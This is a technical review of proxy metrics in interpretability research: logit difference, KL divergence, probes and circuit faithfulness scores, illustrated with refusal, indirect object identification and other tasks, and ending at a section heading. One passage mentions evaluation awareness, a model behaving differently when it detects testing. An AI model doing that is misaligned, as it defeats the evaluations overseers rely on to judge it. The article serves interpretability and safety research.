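# Proxy metrics for model behavior in interpretability research

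## What a proxy metric is and why interpretability papers use one

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Papers on language models usually make claims about behavior, such as that some part of the model makes it answer correctly, flatter the user or refuse a request. Behavior here means what the model outputs under a stated set of prompts and a stated rule for choosing words, scored by a stated criterion. Many papers measure a proxy metric in place of the behavior. This is a quantity that takes less compute or is easier to analyze, such as the gap between the scores of two candidate words.

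Suppose a researcher concludes that "this component makes the model refuse". The direct test would be to alter the component, have the model write full responses to harmful requests, and grade them. But often the researcher has only a number measured before the model writes its first word. How well that number supports the claim depends on how a model gets from a prompt to a response.

### From a prompt to a response

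A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. These components add their outputs to the vector they read and leave the rest of it in place. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after L layers, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

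h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to L,

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and each bracket holds what one layer added.

At the last position the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This yields a raw score, or logit, for each candidate next token. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum, which gives probabilities. It follows that the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on their logit difference:

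p(a) / p(b) = exp(logit(a) − logit(b)).

A difference of 2 makes token a about 7.4 times as likely as token b, regardless of the probabilities of the other tokens. The difference is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. At temperature 2, the same logit gap of 2 gives odds of only 2.7 to 1. The model appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again, so every choice affects the ones after it. Each run is a forward pass, and a response of 300 tokens takes about 300 of them.

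### Reading and changing a model's internals

A model's activations are the vectors it computes internally. The crudest way to test a component is ablation, which removes its contribution by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its activations from another prompt.

Activation patching makes the substitution more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a change in the output suggests that the component helps process which landmark is named.

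For refusal, a suitable pair might be "Write a phishing email to a bank's customers" and "Write a welcome email to a bank's customers". Patching from the harmless run into the harmful one tests whether the component is necessary for the refusal, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. The results can differ. For example, if either of two heads can trigger a refusal alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, so replacing only one doesn't prevent the refusal.

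Barez and colleagues define the effect of a patch as M(ordinary run) − M(patched run), where M is a single number computed from the model's output. The researcher chooses M, and most proxy metrics come from this choice.

Researchers also patch or ablate many components together. A circuit is a subset of components and connections proposed as the mechanism for a task. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's output when researchers ablate everything outside it.

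Interpretability papers also often use probes, steering and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a property from activations, such as whether a request is harmful. They score it by accuracy or by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs to change its output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Some features respond to recognizable topics or situations, and a researcher may label one "refusal".

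### Four kinds of proxy metric

It helps to sort the common metrics by what they read.

| What the metric reads | Common measures | In the refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| A few output tokens | Logit difference, log-probability of a phrase | Score of "Sorry" against "Sure" as the first token |
| The whole output distribution | KL divergence | Distance between the next-token distributions with and without the component |
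| Information inside the model | Probe accuracy, AUROC | How well a probe on the component's output separates refused from answered requests |
| Quality of a substitute for the activations | Reconstruction error, loss recovered | How well an SAE with a "refusal" feature rebuilds the activations |

Researchers who use a metric based on a few tokens must choose which tokens to measure. For refusal, *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the log-odds of a set of refusal-related tokens against all others at the first decoding step, while *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't". KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one output distribution is from another, doesn't require this choice, but it counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to refusal.

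Some internal metrics don't involve a probe. Heimersheim and Nanda mention one head's attention to a particular word, or the activation of a single neuron or SAE feature. Loss recovered, the usual check on an SAE, is the share of next-token prediction performance that remains when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations. If the model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with the activations ablated and 3.5 with the reconstructions, loss recovered is 90 percent. This metric measures prediction over a body of text, and refusals may be a tiny part of that text.

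(Barez and colleagues also discuss a "proxy fidelity problem", but their proxies are substitute models, SAEs among them, and their worry is whether the substitute computes its answer in the same way as the original. A proxy metric is a number.)

A proxy can be a useful metric, but it is easy to confuse whether a score predicts the available proxy with whether the same ranking predicts what the claim is about. The audit procedure in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) treats these questions separately. For example, a probe could predict very well whether a response will begin with "I" but only poorly whether it will be a refusal.

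### Why researchers use them

The most obvious reason to use a proxy metric is that it takes less work than measuring the behavior directly. For its refusal experiments, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) collected eight completions per prompt from each of two models on 461 prompts, and a judge had to label all 7,376 responses as complying, refusing or ambiguous. Computing a logit difference takes one forward pass per prompt and doesn't require a judge.

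The compute saved by a proxy metric grows quickly when a study tests components one by one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar" after seeing a few examples in the prompt. One of its maps shows the effect of removing each of the 480 attention heads in fifteen layers of Qwen3-4B over 144 prompts, which takes 69,120 forward passes. The same map for refusal, with eight sampled responses per prompt, would require generating and grading about 553,000 responses.

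The second reason is that behavior often changes in jumps while its causes add up gradually. Gao and Gao's metric is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. Removing a single head from Qwen3-4B never lowered the margin by more than 0.14 nats, and the average margin was 1.3. A drop of 0.14 from that average takes the correct label from about 3.7 times as likely as the other to about 3.2 times, so the model still gives the right answer. But removing twenty of the heads that look up the label lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. A count of correct answers could easily have missed the effect of all twenty label-lookup heads if they were removed one at a time.

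Heimersheim and Nanda also warn of the opposite error, in which a discrete score can attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to push the model over the threshold. A refusal rate has the same weakness because it counts each response as either a refusal or not.

The third reason applies to logit difference in particular. The final residual stream is a sum, and a logit is that sum multiplied by a fixed row of a matrix after a rescaling, so the logit difference is also a sum, with one term per component. In Gao and Gao's notation,

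logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w·e + Σ w·a_i + Σ w·m_l) / ρ.

Here e is the starting vector, the a_i are the outputs of the attention heads, the m_l are the outputs of the MLPs, w is the direction in the residual stream that favors label y over label y′, and ρ is the scale of the final vector. Each term divided by ρ is one component's direct share of the margin. The shares added up to the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. On one set of prompts, the margin in Qwen3-4B was +0.68. Attention in layers 30–35 contributed +0.66, attention in layers 21–29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11.

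Probabilities, unlike logits, can't be split into a fixed contribution from each component. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The logit difference is only nearly linear, because ρ depends on all the components together. A larger problem is that the accounting credits whichever component wrote last. When Gao and Gao flipped the class in the prompt, the lookup layers directly wrote 0.36 nats of a 1.33-nat swing. When they patched twenty lookup heads on a different set of prompts, those heads carried about 60 percent of the change, mostly through later components. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains how such gaps arise. Later attention heads can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and a later MLP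 can turn an output with no direct effect on the answer into one that affects it. An early head that detects harmful requests could therefore be essential to refusal yet receive almost no direct credit for the word "Sorry".

### From the number to the claim

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists "metric sufficiency" among the assumptions behind claims from activation patching, meaning that the metric reflects the property the claim is about. For the refusal claim, this assumption covers four steps: from an internal quantity to next-token scores, from those scores to a chosen token, from the token to a full response, and from the response to behavior in use. A probe measures the internal quantity, so using it as the metric relies on all four steps, while a logit difference measures next-token scores and relies on the last three.

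**From an internal quantity to next-token scores.** For an internal quantity to predict next-token scores, the model has to use the information that the metric detects. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked several models how many times a letter occurs in a word. Linear probes could read the count from the models' early and middle layers, but the models' accuracy was close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three counts. Components in the last layers were lowering the correct answer's score. Similarly, a probe may find that a model represents a request as harmful just before the model complies with it.

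A shift in token scores changes the model's output only if it is large enough, and in the right place, to change which token is chosen. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that a small change near a decision boundary can flip an answer while a larger one elsewhere leaves it unchanged. The metric also has to include the tokens the model is likely to choose. If ablating a component lowers the score of "Sorry" relative to "Sure", but the model was going to open with "Unfortunately" anyway, the output doesn't change. Under sampling, the model chooses each token at some rate that depends on the temperature, so a claim about refusal needs to name its decoding rule. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), for example, addresses how to preserve refusals at high temperature.

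For some tasks, such as counting the letters in a word, the answer is one token long, so the chosen token is the whole response. Barez and colleagues observe that many studies treat the predicted next token as a sign of the model's behavior, including "yes" or "no" in reply to a malicious query. For a refusal, however, the text after that token still matters.

A first-token metric is a good proxy only if the first token determines the rest of the response, at least for the property being measured. A response that starts with "I" could be a refusal ("I can't help with that") or an offer to help ("I'd be happy to"). *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers to multiple-choice questions and found that the scores were a very poor indicator of what instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) answered. It raises particular concern about questions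 that models are likely to refuse.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports how forcing a model to start its answer with different tokens affected its accuracy on grade-school mathematics. The instruction-tuned model Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 3 in 10 million, yet forcing it to start with lower-ranked tokens barely changed how often it solved the problem. In the base version, before instruction tuning, correctness fell from 70 percent with the top-ranked token to 55 percent with the twentieth. How well the first token predicts behavior therefore depends on the model, and presumably also on the behavior being predicted. The first token may be a better predictor of whether a model will refuse than of whether its arithmetic will be right.

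This step also needs a criterion for what counts as a refusal, and the obvious shortcuts do poorly. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a list of stock refusal phrases against human labels and found that the list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones. Written rubrics do better but can classify the same response differently. For example, if the model only asks the user to supply some missing text, the judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* would label the response ambiguous. The rubric in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) counts any response without specific, helpful information as a refusal, so read literally, it would count this one.

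A model's full responses to test prompts indicate how it will behave in use only if those prompts resemble the ones it will meet there. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts tested. A component that controls refusal of one-line requests in English may do little in a long conversation or in another language. The model may also respond differently if it detects that it is being tested, a possibility researchers call evaluation awareness. Barez and colleagues add that interventions can fail silently when inputs change. If a developer steers a model toward refusal and the steering stops working on some unfamiliar kind of request, the first sign may be the model answering a request it should have refused.

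## Choosing the number to report in a patching experiment

A patching experiment usually gives one number per component, and the choice of metric determines which components look important. In the landmark example, the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Researchers often patch from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how far the output moves from the corrupted answer, r′ ("Paris"), toward the clean answer, r ("Rome").

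### The formulas

The common metrics all start from the same logits. Below, z(t) is the logit of token t, and p(t) is its probability after softmax.

| Metric | Formula | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(r) − z(r′) | Any shift between the two chosen tokens | A third token overtaking both |
| Log probability | log p(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp z(t) | Gains and losses of r against the whole vocabulary | Added confidence once p(r) is near 1 |
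| Probability | p(r) = exp z(r) / Σ exp z(t) | How often sampling at temperature 1 picks r | Logit changes while p(r) is near 0 or 1 |
| Accuracy or rank | Accuracy: 1 if r has the highest logit, otherwise 0. Rank: 1 + the number of tokens with a higher logit | Changes in the order of the tokens | Any shift that leaves the order alone |
| KL divergence | Σ p_clean(t) · log(p_clean(t) / p_patched(t)) | Change anywhere in the distribution | Whether the change has to do with the task |

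Researchers often rescale the result as

recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted),

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Recovery is unstable when the clean and corrupted runs score almost the same, because the denominator is then close to zero. In their letter-counting study, Datta and colleagues therefore kept only prompt pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

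### An example with three tokens

A model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, with logits A = 4, B = 2 and C = 0. A is the right answer, B is the alternative the researcher chose for the logit difference, and C is a token the researcher isn't tracking. Suppose that ablating one component raises C by 5, and ablating another lowers A by 1.5.

| | Before | C raised by 5 | A lowered by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
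| Logit difference, A − B | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Log probability of A | −0.14 | −1.35 | −0.52 |
| Probability of A | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Top token | A | C | A |
| KL from the original, in nats | 0 | 1.13 | 0.18 |

If the model decodes greedily, the logit difference is misleading in both cases. Raising C's logit changes the model's answer to C but leaves the difference at 2. Lowering A's logit removes 75 percent of the difference, but the model still answers A.

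Sampling changes the second conclusion. At temperature 1, lowering A takes the model from about 87 answers of A in 100 to about 59, so the large drop in logit difference reflects a real loss. At temperature 0.5, the fall is from 98 to 73. Whether the component matters for the answer depends on the decoding rule, so readers can't tell from the logit difference alone.

If ablating the component causes the same 1.5 drop on other prompts, then under greedy decoding it will flip the answer wherever A's logit starts less than 1.5 above its nearest competitor's. An average logit difference doesn't show how many prompts have a margin that small, so a researcher would also need the spread of starting margins.

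KL divergence gives the larger score to the ablation that changes the greedy answer, but no fixed value of KL marks the point where an answer changes. How much a given logit shift adds to KL depends on the token's probability. For small changes, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the approximation

KL ≈ ½ Σ p(t) · (δ(t) − δ̄)²,

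where δ(t) is the change in token t's logit and δ̄ is the average change, weighted by probability. In the example, lowering A's logit by 1 produces a KL of 0.073 nats. Raising C's by 1 produces only 0.011, because C starts with less than 2 percent of the probability.

This weighting does not depend on which tokens matter for the task. Suppose a model opens a refusal with "Sorry" 60 percent of the time and "Unfortunately" 30 percent of the time, and a patch swaps the two probabilities. The KL is 0.21 nats, more than in the ablation that lowered A, although the model may refuse as often as before.

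### Probability and logit difference in GPT-2

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports an early systematic comparison of these metrics. The models it tested are now old and had at most 6 billion parameters, but later papers still cite its results to justify their choice of metric.

Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its MLP layers, mainly while processing the last token of the subject's name. In one experiment on factual recall in this model, Zhang and Nanda patched five adjacent MLP layers at a time, at every token position, on 145 pairs of prompts. They made the corrupted runs in two ways, by swapping the subject for another and by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. They then summed the patching effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the corresponding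 sum for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Each ratio compares token positions within one metric. The 4.33 for probability means that the last subject token had 4.33 times the summed effect of the middle ones. It doesn't mean that effects were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability as when measured by logit difference.

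With swapped subjects, both metrics ranked the last subject token first, though logit difference did so only narrowly. With noise, they ranked the positions in opposite orders. So the evidence for Meng and colleagues' hypothesis looks strong or weak depending on the metric, even with the same model and patches. The experiment doesn't settle which map is right, and Zhang and Nanda didn't treat the hypothesis as ground truth. The map is probably sharper under probability because probability depends exponentially on the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks the others.

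Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified two such attention heads in the model. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

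When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", the probability of the original answer fell to 0.03. Patching in a harmful head could then lower it by at most 0.03. The detection threshold was a drop of 0.027, so a head had to remove nine-tenths of the remaining probability for the probability metric to detect it. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, so the probability metric missed that head, while logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. Corrupting the prompt with Gaussian noise left the probability at 0.13, and the probability metric found both heads. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones left it at only 0.0005, and the probability metric found neither head, though logit difference still could.

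In a different test, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the first mention of each name. KL divergence detected the three heads that copy the right name into the answer but neither of the two that suppress it. Logit difference detected all five.

Dividing by a small probability creates the opposite problem. For arithmetic in the model GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda tried a metric from earlier work that divides the change in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. The metric peaked extremely sharply at certain layers. They traced the peak to the denominator, which was usually tiny and so magnified the differences between layers.

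### The case for logit difference

Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference and advised against probability. A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda expressed the same preference in their guide and explained more of the reasoning.

They value logit difference for its near-linearity and for the control it gives over what the experiment measures. If a head raises the logit of every name equally, its effect cancels out of the difference between "Mary" and "John", but it would still raise the log probability of "Mary". They also argue that a component with a constant effect on the logits changes the logit difference by the same amount in every run, which isn't true of probability. For example, a head that always subtracts 1 from the logit of the repeated name always adds 1 to the logit difference.

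Log probability has some of the same advantages, but it saturates because it can never exceed zero. In the three-token example, raising A's logit from 4 to 8 triples the logit difference, from 2 to 6, but adds only 0.14 to the log probability. A patch that makes a confident model much more confident would therefore appear to have almost no effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda's main worry about logit difference is a false positive, in which a patch seems to restore the right answer but has only suppressed the wrong one. Suppose the clean run gives "Rome" a logit of 4 and "Paris" 2, and the corrupted run swaps these values, with an unrelated token at 0 in both. A patch into the corrupted run lowers "Paris" to 2 and raises the unrelated token to 4. The logit difference moves from −2 to 0, a recovery of 50 percent. But the logit of "Rome" hasn't changed, and its probability has fallen from 0.12 to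 0.11.

One recommendation is to check the clean and corrupted answers separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for patches at all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 160 pairs of prompts. It reports the log probability of each answer alongside the logit difference, so a reader can see which answer's probability changed.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics, since each takes little compute once the forward pass is done. Where the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most. This preference applies mainly to exploratory work, where a researcher patches components one at a time and wants to see partial effects. They think accuracy can be a good fit for confirming a finished circuit, because the researcher in some sense cares about whether the model gets the question right.

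### What recent papers subtract, and from what

The 2026 papers discussed here mostly use logit difference, but they define it in several ways. The definition affects how closely the metric follows the model's answer.

Datta and colleagues subtract the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers from the logit of the right one. They chose this metric for patching because it is linear in the residual stream, while probabilities drop quickly once a token is no longer among the top predictions. The metric can be positive even when a wrong answer has the highest logit, although they describe a positive value as the model favoring the right answer. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 3 and the two wrong answers have 4 and 0, the metric is +1 but the model answers wrongly. Their filter for patching required a positive value on the clean prompt, so it could admit prompts that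 the model gets wrong.

They also use a probability gap, which is the probability of the model's actual answer minus that of the right answer. The gap is zero when the right answer is the most likely token and positive when another token is more likely, so it directly tracks whether the greedy answer is right. They use the gap only to measure how strongly the model suppresses the right answer at the output, and they calculate accuracy from the top token.

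*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how models put their confidence into words such as "highly likely". Its metric subtracts an average over the nine confidence levels that the model didn't choose. The paper also reports how often an intervention changes the top token, which covers cases where the average moves but the answer doesn't. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models compare numbers, reports recovery of the logit difference and also checks whether the patched model's top token, out of the full vocabulary, is the intended one. In some cases it almost never was, and the paper notes that recovery then measures how far the logit difference moved, not whether the answer changed. The clean and corrupted runs were typically 10 to 13 logits apart, so a recovery of 20 percent is a shift of at least 2 logits, which can still leave the answer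 unchanged.

Some tasks have no single right token. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) compares prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, with "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or event. Its metric is the average logit of 401 to 450 nouns for people, depending on the model, minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for inanimate things.

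The researchers considered two alternatives to averaging over all the nouns in each set. One averaged only the highest-scoring nouns, in case hundreds of irrelevant words diluted the signal. The other was a difference in average probability. They kept the full average because it covers the whole contrast, was stable across four models and avoided the compressed range of the probability scores. These reasons concern how the scores were distributed and don't show that the full average best predicts which noun the model would write.

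The average can favor one set of nouns when the model is more likely to choose from the other. Suppose each set has only two nouns, with logits of 5 and 0 for the people and 3 and 3 for the things. The metric is −0.5, which counts as a preference for things, but the model would name a person 79 percent of the time. Punzo and colleagues used the sign of this metric to decide whether a model had succeeded on a pair of prompts. The models passed on 45 to 50 percent of 9,532 pairs, against 25 percent expected by chance, and only those pairs went into the circuit search. Because the filter uses the same metric, it can't catch pairs where the metric doesn't match the model's choice of noun.

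Summing the probabilities in each set before taking logarithms avoids this problem and gives +1.3 in the example. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, does this with four tokens for "acceptable" or "yes" and four for "unacceptable" or "no". The paper uses log scores rather than probabilities because the model gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59 percent of examples, which made shifts in probability negligible. That is a good reason to use log scores when looking for small internal effects, but not when the claim is about the verdicts. Moving the log-odds of "acceptable" from −6 to −4 is a sizable shift on the log scale, but it changes fewer than 2 sampled verdicts in 100.

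*Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the probability difference, p(r) − p(r′), for tasks where other tokens receive much of the probability. It lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare. In the three-token example, this metric does reflect the rise of C, falling from 0.75 to 0.22. But it also falls to 0.23 when A drops by 1.5, so its value is nearly the same for the ablation that changes the greedy answer and the one that doesn't.

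Answers longer than one token need another adjustment. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, "127" and "185" share a first token, so the first-token logit difference between them is always zero. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in each candidate answer, giving the model the answer's earlier tokens before scoring each one. The metric is the difference between the two sums. It distinguishes the full numbers, but the researcher picks both candidates, and the model may write a different answer.

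### When several metrics agree

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, chose the tokens for their metric from the models' own predictions. They steered three models toward or away from refusal and asked which connections carry the effect. At each position in a response, they used the logit difference between the steered model's top token and the unsteered model's top token. They excluded positions where the two tokens were the same, which left 40,473 of 153,896 positions in Gemma 2 2B.

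Steering changes the whole output distribution, so they checked the result against a version of KL. Plain KL from the unsteered output can give a high score to a connection that pushes the model somewhere new, away from both the steered and the unsteered response. Their directional KL corrects for this:

KL(unsteered, patched) − KL(steered, patched).

The metric is high only if the patched output is far from the unsteered distribution and close to the steered one. The analysis was repeated with all positions, then with only those where steering had moved the distribution by at least 1 nat, and with only those where it had moved it by at least 5 nats.

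Circuits found with the two metrics scored about equally well on faithfulness. The 1-nat version did slightly better than the others and the 5-nat version slightly worse, perhaps because the 5-nat version left only 2,423 positions. Cheng and colleagues kept logit difference because it is more established. The agreement suggests that their circuits don't depend much on using only two tokens. But they also define faithfulness by logit difference, so the comparison tests one next-token metric with another and doesn't involve the written responses.

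Geng and colleagues tested whether metrics are always right when they agree on which of two circuits is better. They scored pairs of equal-sized circuits by KL, logit difference and probability difference, then checked which circuit in each pair did better on new prompts. In most tasks, they measured this by how often a circuit's answer matched the full model's. Among circuits that automated methods had found in four language-model tasks, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5 percent. In 144 of these, it was worse by at least 5 percentage points.

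KL alone ranked the worse circuit higher in 18 to 41 percent of comparisons, depending on what replaced the ablated activations. All three metrics ranked the worse circuit higher much less often, which gives some support to Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to compute several metrics. But the three scores came from the same runs of the same circuits, so anything that distorts a run can distort all three, and the mistakes showed up only in the comparison with the full model's answers.

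A next-token score can also disagree with what the model writes. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, edited prompts rather than activations, and measured both the next-token score and the written answer. In one item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to pick one of six films, and said it had rejected film A because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death to that profile, the model switched to film A in its written answer. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its choice.

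Rastogi also made the model answer with a single letter and recorded the probability of A. It was 0.055 with the original profile, 0.079 with the relevant sentence and 0.089 with the irrelevant one. The irrelevant sentence therefore raised the probability more, even though only the relevant one changed the written choice. Over the whole study, the two measures agreed in direction on all six comparisons of relevant with irrelevant sentences, but disagreed on four of the six comparisons of where the sentence was placed.

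## Scoring a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's output

Patching components one at a time produces a list of parts that seem to matter. To claim that some of them form the mechanism for a task, a researcher has to run them together as a circuit and measure its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the model's output. The best-known case is the John-and-Mary task from the previous section, called indirect object identification (IOI), which uses prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explained how GPT-2 small performs this task using a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

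### Computing faithfulness

The test of the IOI circuit works as follows.

1. Run the full model on the prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose this is 4.
2. Run the model on similar sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and average each head's output. These averages still reflect the kind of sentence, but not which name occurs twice.
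3. Run the original prompt again, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average.
4. Record the new logit difference. Suppose this is 3.5.
5. Divide the second difference by the first, which gives 87.5 percent.

Over a set of prompts, the formula is

faithfulness = mean(logit difference of the circuit) / mean(logit difference of the full model).

Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 87 percent. A score above 100 percent means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means it favors the wrong name.

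Because the formula divides one average by another, errors in opposite directions cancel. If the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 9 and −1, the circuit's average is 4 and its faithfulness is 100 percent. But the circuit gives "John" the higher logit on the second prompt, so half its answers are wrong. Dividing for each prompt before averaging doesn't help here, since 225 percent and −25 percent also average to 100. The average absolute error (5 logits) or a count of matching answers would reveal the problem.

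Wang and colleagues also tested whether their circuit was complete, meaning that it responds like the full model when both lose the same parts, and minimal, meaning that it has no irrelevant parts. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, show with toy examples that different circuits can pass all three tests. In one example, a node does the whole task while two others always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The first node alone passes every test, and so do all three nodes together, because removing just one of the constant nodes makes the answer wrong.

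### How far the ablation moves the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind any such score.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads, neurons or sparse features |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, a single connection to a later component (an edge), or a whole path from input to output |
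| Replacement value | Zeros, noise, an average, or activations from another prompt (resampling) |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two made all of these choices the same way. They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those the circuit doesn't list. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that this kind of test can make a circuit look better than it is.

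When Miller and colleagues ablated the unlisted edges instead, the average recovery rose from 87 percent to nearly 150 percent, according to their blog post about the paper, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. This means the circuit as described exaggerated the model's preference for the right name. Scores were lower when ablated activations were replaced with resampled ones rather than averages, and when ablation covered every token position rather than only the specified ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

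The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87 percent. Sentences with the names in the order John, Mary, Mary, John scored lower than those with the order Mary, John, Mary, John. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also found that the choice of prompts had a large effect. With 5 percent of GPT-2's edges, a circuit found on ordinary two-person IOI prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts, while a circuit found on a version with filler had a faithfulness of 0.33 on the ordinary prompts.

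Averaging before or after dividing changes the score when the full model is more confident on some prompts than on others. If the model's logit differences are 8 and 1 and the circuit's are 6 and 2, dividing the averages gives 89 percent, but averaging the two ratios gives 138 percent. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit by averaging the ratios. Some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's own difference was close to zero. *Query Circuits* (2025) found a normalized score of this type too unstable for circuits that explain the answer to a single question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and proposed a different measure.

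*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found a separate circuit of the same size for each prompt, and the error still varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The spread therefore doesn't come only from using one circuit for all prompts. Adding edges to a circuit could even increase the error, so a poor score on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit is missing something.

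Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit has to include the part of the model that computes this. Averages over IOI sentences preserve this information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Resampling can add information as well as remove it. In a task where the model names an athlete's sport, a fully ablated model was right about 33 percent of the time with averaged activations, as expected from guessing among three sports. With activations resampled from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it was right 0 percent of the time, because those activations pushed it toward the other sport.

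Miller and colleagues also tested this idea on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Three circuit-finding algorithms had seemed to recover the true circuits poorly. But the supposed true circuits contained the edges needed under zero ablation, while the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it. When they used resampling both to define the true circuits and to run the algorithms, and had every algorithm score edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

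A commenter on the blog post argued that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation, and the post's writers agreed. On this view, some of the disagreement between scores is harmless, because researchers are using the scores to answer different questions. But no question about GPT-2 justifies averaging over only four prompts. Faithfulness scores also contain some measurement error, which researchers can reduce by using more prompts.

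### Scoring circuits of many sizes

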